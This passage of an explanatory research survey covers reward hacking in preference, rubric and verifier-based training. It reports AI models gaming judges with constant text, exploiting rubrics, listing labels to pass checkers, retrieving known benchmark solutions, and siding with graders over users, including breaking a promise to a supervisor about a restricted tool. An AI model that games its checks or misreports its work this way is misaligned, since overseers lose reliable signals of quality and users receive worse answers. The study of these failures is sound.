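| Group preference matching | 40% red, 60% blue | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
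| Max-min | 67% red, 33% blue | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Personalized | Each person's favorite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The highest score gives the best overall average of the first four policies, but only because of the values chosen here. If red were worth 0.1 to the three people who rank it second, nobody's ranking would change, but red's average would fall to 0.46, below the minimax winner's 0.60.

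Max-min training needs more information than the other methods, because the developer has to know or infer which group each person belongs to and how much they value each answer. It also gives a very small group as much influence as a large one whenever the small group is worst off. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise a similar concern about maximizing average benefit, warning that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

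Personalized rewards avoid much of the conflict by training a model to give different people different answers. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that infer a person's tastes from their earlier choices, including one that can adapt to a new user after a few examples. In the admissions example, a chatbot with access to students' family incomes could mention the Pell Grant only to those who might qualify.

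Personalization turns hidden context into an input, but the model must learn something about each user and may misuse it. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues described earlier, adding a matching user profile made models agree inappropriately more often. Personalization also can't settle disagreements about answers that affect other people, such as whether a chatbot should help with a dangerous request. The developer still needs one policy for those answers and must decide whose preferences should count and by how much.

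## Do preference games, several scores, rubrics or automatic checks stop reward hacking?

Whichever people's preferences a developer decides to serve, training needs some measure of them, and a policy can exploit that measure. The fixes described earlier keep a single learned score and are meant to make it harder to exploit. Developers can also replace the score with a preference model, several scores, a written rubric or a program that checks answers.

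### Can a policy exploit a preference model?

Preference games may not stop reward hacking, because in practice the judge is an AI judge or a preference model that has learned from a limited set of comparisons. Either can be wrong about unfamiliar answers, just as a reward model can. Munos and colleagues write that optimizing preferences directly, instead of a learned reward, could avoid reward hacking. This would be plausible if people judged every answer during training, although a policy could still exploit their mistakes.

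Suppose a preference model wrongly predicts that a confident but empty answer beats every other answer 95% of the time. The minimax winner then always gives that answer, because nothing else beats it. The guarantee that no policy beats the minimax winner more than half the time applies only to the preference model's predictions, so people might still reject the answer nearly every time.

Win rates offer some protection because they can't exceed 100%, whereas a reward model can overrate an answer by any amount. In the game with a KL penalty, the equilibrium multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(d/τ), where d is the difference between their win rates against the policy. If an exploit always beats ordinary answers, which tie with one another, d is ½. With τ = 0.025, the exploit's odds against an ordinary answer still rise by a factor of e^20.

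RLHF with β = 0.1 would raise them by the same factor if the reward model scored the exploit two points higher. The two settings are comparable because they treat small differences in score alike, with a small lead of r points raising the win rate by about r/4. So an exploit in the game can gain no more than it would from a two-point lead over ordinary answers in RLHF, whereas the gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found led by 26 points.

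This limit helps only against extremely rare exploits. The factor e^20 is about 485 million, so an exploit found in one in a million of the reference policy's answers would still dominate after training. The limit comes from the win rate rather than the preference model, so a developer could get the same protection by using a scalar reward model to compare answers and training on the share of wins.

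Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue heuristically in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that preference models might even be easier to exploit than reward models. One reason to expect this is that preference models are more flexible. A reward model describes a thousand answers with a thousand scores, while a preference model can make a separate error about each of the 499,500 pairs. However, an error about one pair helps a policy that gives one of the answers only if its opponent often gives the other.

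Formenti and colleagues measured such errors by training five preference models on separate parts of a public dataset, using an AI judge's labels. On new prompts, the models' average prediction differed from the judge's label 24.3% of the time. The rate was 40.6% for the tenth of comparisons on which the models disagreed most and still 8% for the tenth on which they disagreed least, so disagreement doesn't reveal every mistake.

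Formenti and colleagues then trained one language model to write answers that made the five models disagree and another to write answers that resisted this. Comparisons with both strong disagreement and a wrong verdict rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of the total. Wrong verdicts overall fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, so a larger share of the errors could be found by looking for strong disagreement. They suggest having people label these comparisons, but have not yet tested whether this makes a preference model harder to exploit.

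Other researchers also treat preference models as exploitable. *RRM* (2024) uses a pairwise model because pairwise models tend to outperform scalar ones, then tries to remove the model's spurious features. Christoph Dann, one of Swamy's coauthors, later cowrote a paper on mitigating "preference hacking".

In a controlled comparison, researchers would train a reward model and a preference model of the same size on the same labels from a gold judge, then train policies against each and record when the gold judge's ratings began to fall. None of the experiments by Swamy, Munos, Hosseini or their colleagues makes this comparison. Hosseini and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same data but compared them at only one level of optimization.

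The closest evidence comes from Raychev and colleagues, whose judges compared stories in pairs. The policies' gold ratings still rose and then fell, so pairwise comparison doesn't prevent overoptimization. The experiment doesn't show whether the decline starts earlier or later than it would with a scalar reward model.

### Constant answers that won benchmarks

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI judge, a version of GPT-4, with a program that gave the same reply to every prompt. The reply had nothing to do with the prompts, so any person would have rejected it.

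| Benchmark | What the judge does | Constant text | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Compares two answers | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Compares two answers | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Scores one answer from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Texts that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The successful text interfered with how the judge parsed the comparison, and an automatic search made it more effective. Zheng and colleagues ran the search on other prompts, so the text did not depend on knowing the benchmark's questions. Length control raised the text's win rate because the text was short. Without length control, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 76.9%.

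The text worked whether the judge compared two answers or scored one, so comparing answers gave no protection. But this was a deliberate attack on an older judge, and a policy in training would have to find such a text on its own. Newer judges have related weaknesses. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which AI judges accepted stray symbols and generic opening phrases as answers.

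### A game with uncertain preferences

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, start from the fact that developers can only estimate preferences. They add an adversary to the game that can change the preference model's probabilities within a budget ρ. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy π maximizes

min over π′ and p of P_p(π beats π′),

where π′ is the opponent and p is any set of win rates close enough to the estimates. The budget limits the sum, over all pairs of answers, of the KL divergence between the new win rate and the estimated one. If the true preferences lie within the budget, the policy's win rate can't fall below this worst case.

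The adversary uses 0.0008 of its budget to turn an estimated win rate of 52% into a tie, and 0.51 to turn 90% into a tie. It can therefore easily undo an advantage that rests on a narrow majority, so the policy learns not to rely on one. This helps when the estimates are noisy or when the model's users differ somewhat from the labelers.

It is less useful against reward hacking, where the preference model is often confidently wrong. For example, the preference model gives the empty answer a predicted win rate of 95%. An adversary with a budget of 0.2 can reduce this to about 76% against one other answer, but doing so uses the whole budget and leaves none for the remaining pairs, so the empty answer still wins even in the worst case the policy considers.

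Ahmed and colleagues first tested the method on 60 small games in which three answers formed a cycle with one very narrow majority. When the test and training budgets matched, the robust policy had a better worst case than ordinary Nash training in all 60 games. But a policy trained for a budget of 0.4 did worse on average than ordinary training when the test budget was 0.1 or less.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using a pairwise preference model. The preference model's choices formed a cycle in about 1.4% of the sets of three summaries they checked. Three AI judges not used in training compared the robust policy's summaries with those from Nash-MD. The robust policy won between 58% and 73% of the time in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth.

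This shows that the robust policy can hold up when the judge changes, which is some evidence that it was not exploiting the original preference model. But Ahmed and colleagues compared finished policies and did not track how quality changed as optimization increased. They also state that their experiments do not verify the method's guarantees.

### Several scores instead of one

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) argued that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022), disputed the assumption that the reward can be a single number and argued for agents with several explicit objectives. It also argued that even a scalar reward that produced intelligent behavior would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behavior.

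This dispute is mainly about what a single reward can express. It doesn't settle whether several learned scores are harder to exploit than one, because each is still a proxy. If the developer adds the scores with fixed weights, the result is a single score again, and exploiting any part raises the total.

Keeping the scores separate can help if a high value on one can't make up for a low value on another. Suppose a helpfulness score stops tracking real quality above 3. A response that exploits this scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for accuracy, while a good answer scores 3 and 5. If training adds the scores, the exploit gets 10 and the good answer gets 8. Capping helpfulness at 3 before adding lowers the exploit's total to 3 and leaves the good answer's at 8.

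In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Ted Moskovitz and colleagues set limits of this kind on the policy's average for each score, at the point where the score stops being a useful proxy. Training adjusts the weight of each score to keep its average within that limit. No fixed score for individual answers can express such limits on averages, as the earlier example of a chatbot with a 1% limit on harmful answers showed.

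The limits are hard to set. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the point where a score stops being useful depends on how the scores are correlated, so a developer can't set each limit separately. Finding these points also requires a better measure of quality than the scores themselves. A limit caps how much a policy can gain from an exploit, but the policy may still use the exploit to reach the limit.

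### How do policies exploit rubrics?

For a medical question, a rubric's criteria might include naming the likely cause and telling the user when to seek urgent care. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the usual reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

With a rubric, a developer can see which criteria an answer met, which is not possible with an ordinary reward model. But the judge may be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion, and the rubric may leave out something important.

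*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the two problems separately. Researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge said the policy had newly met and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

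On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy that learned from the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other policy was still improving at the end of training.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something that wasn't in the answer, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of them.

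The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reward that the three frontier models would have given. The weaker judge's reward kept rising to the end, so it could not show when to stop training.

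Training with a stronger judge did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

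One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether changing the weights would help.

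### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes reward hacking partly to how the reward combines rubric criteria. In its experiments, Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on medical rubrics. An AI judge then assessed how much of each rubric an answer covered and whether the answer met separate criteria written by physicians.

Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

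The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about one point, so deleting the key advice affected the reward about as little as rewording the answer.

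Tests did not support several other explanations for the drop in the score on the physicians' criteria. Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not restore the score, and a stronger KL penalty restored it only when the policy had stopped learning. Grouping the same criteria, and giving an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the lost score.

Grouping works because it changes how much reward each criterion can add. Suppose two easy criteria and one critical criterion have equal weight. An answer that meets only the easy ones earns two thirds of the reward when training adds up the criteria, and nothing when all three must be met. If the policy meets the critical criterion 20% of the time, and meeting one criterion is independent of meeting the others, improving on an easy one raises the expected reward by at most a fifth of the group's full reward.

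The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. With this method, the smaller model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, with coverage of 35.0. Both results are better than with ordinary rubric training, but the score on the physicians' criteria is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Training on example answers from the same dataset by imitation, without reinforcement learning, gave similar coverage and a higher score on the physicians' criteria than the untrained model's.

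The damage appeared only in some domains. When two AI judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing and dialogue. In science, one judge chose the untrained model 1% of the time and the other chose it 90% of the time.

The grouped rubric still gives each answer a single score, but that score was harder to exploit because the rubric combined the same criteria in a better way. Its gains also support keeping some requirements separate, as setting limits on several scores does.

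Other researchers try to fix the rubric or change how training uses it. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the policy doesn't always train on the same rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give an AI judge known biases so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit one. This is hard to determine when a judge has many unknown biases.

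### Are automatic checks safer?

Automatic checks in mathematics and code avoid the errors of estimating preferences, but they still cover only part of what the developer wants. For example, a check on the final answer alone can't separate the valid proofs from the fabricated ones in Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a clear case of reward hacking in puzzles that require a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the correct label for each train, and the checking program accepted these lists because they gave the right result for every example. Helff and colleagues found this shortcut in models trained with automatic checks, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't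 prove that the checks caused the shortcut.

Coding agents have more ways to cheat, because they can use tools and search for information. Rogero describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding software. An AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This is cheating on a test, and the audit doesn't show how the model learned to do it, but when cheating succeeds during training, the reward reinforces it.

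A checker's systematic errors encourage reward hacking more than its random ones do. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a random 20% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.2 on average, so training still favors right answers. But if the checker always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that kind also earns 1, and training will favor it wherever it is easier to produce than a right answer.

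This difference may explain part of a disagreement that *Wrong the Same Way* describes. Some researchers find that training still works when the checker makes errors, and that any cheating comes from the original model. Others find that training amplifies even a small tendency to cheat, and that systematic errors can slow progress or make it collapse.

More monitoring of the training run can't fully solve the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the checker accepted. The record contains the checker's verdicts, which are the same for a right answer and an accepted wrong one. Developers need independent information, such as careful audits of some answers. A method based on such audits reduced cheating and increased correctness in small simulated decision problems.

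Developers can also supplement automatic checks with a learned reward model or an AI judge that assesses whether the answer does what the user intended, as in earlier methods described in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). This can catch answers that meet the literal requirement but miss its purpose. The added model is itself a learned proxy that a policy can exploit, although an answer must now satisfy both it and the automatic checks.

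### Siding with the grader

A policy can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains how it differs from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward with a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it expects good behavior to earn reward.

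This makes reward-seeking hard to measure. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developer's intentions act alike. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model had learned about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that favored one coding style and users who favored the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If the two copies wrote code differently, the difference showed whose preference the model followed:

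grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favors it − rate when the users favor it.

The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model could not imitate an example. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please either users, OpenAI's leadership or the grader. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

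They then applied it to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader over users and OpenAI's leadership at later stages. Comparisons between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so training had not just made the model more responsive to any stated preference.

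The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late model's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it trained on any of the documents, so the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty produced the larger change. Good behavior at this stage may have depended on expecting a reward.

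Models that had learned to cheat showed a similar pattern. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. That version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, had learned to cheat less thoroughly, and its gap changed much less.

These results don't describe the released o3, because the tested versions had no safety training. The measurements cover mainly coding tasks, and the upward trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some difference between the documents favored one party. The study followed one training run, so it doesn't show how much reward-seeking other kinds of reward would produce.

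The finding nevertheless shows a limit to what a more accurate reward can achieve. A perfect grader would leave no errors to exploit while it was grading. But a policy that had learned to maximize the grader's score would receive the same reward as one that had learned the intended goal. The two policies could then behave differently when the grader was absent, or when they predicted that a different grader would score them.
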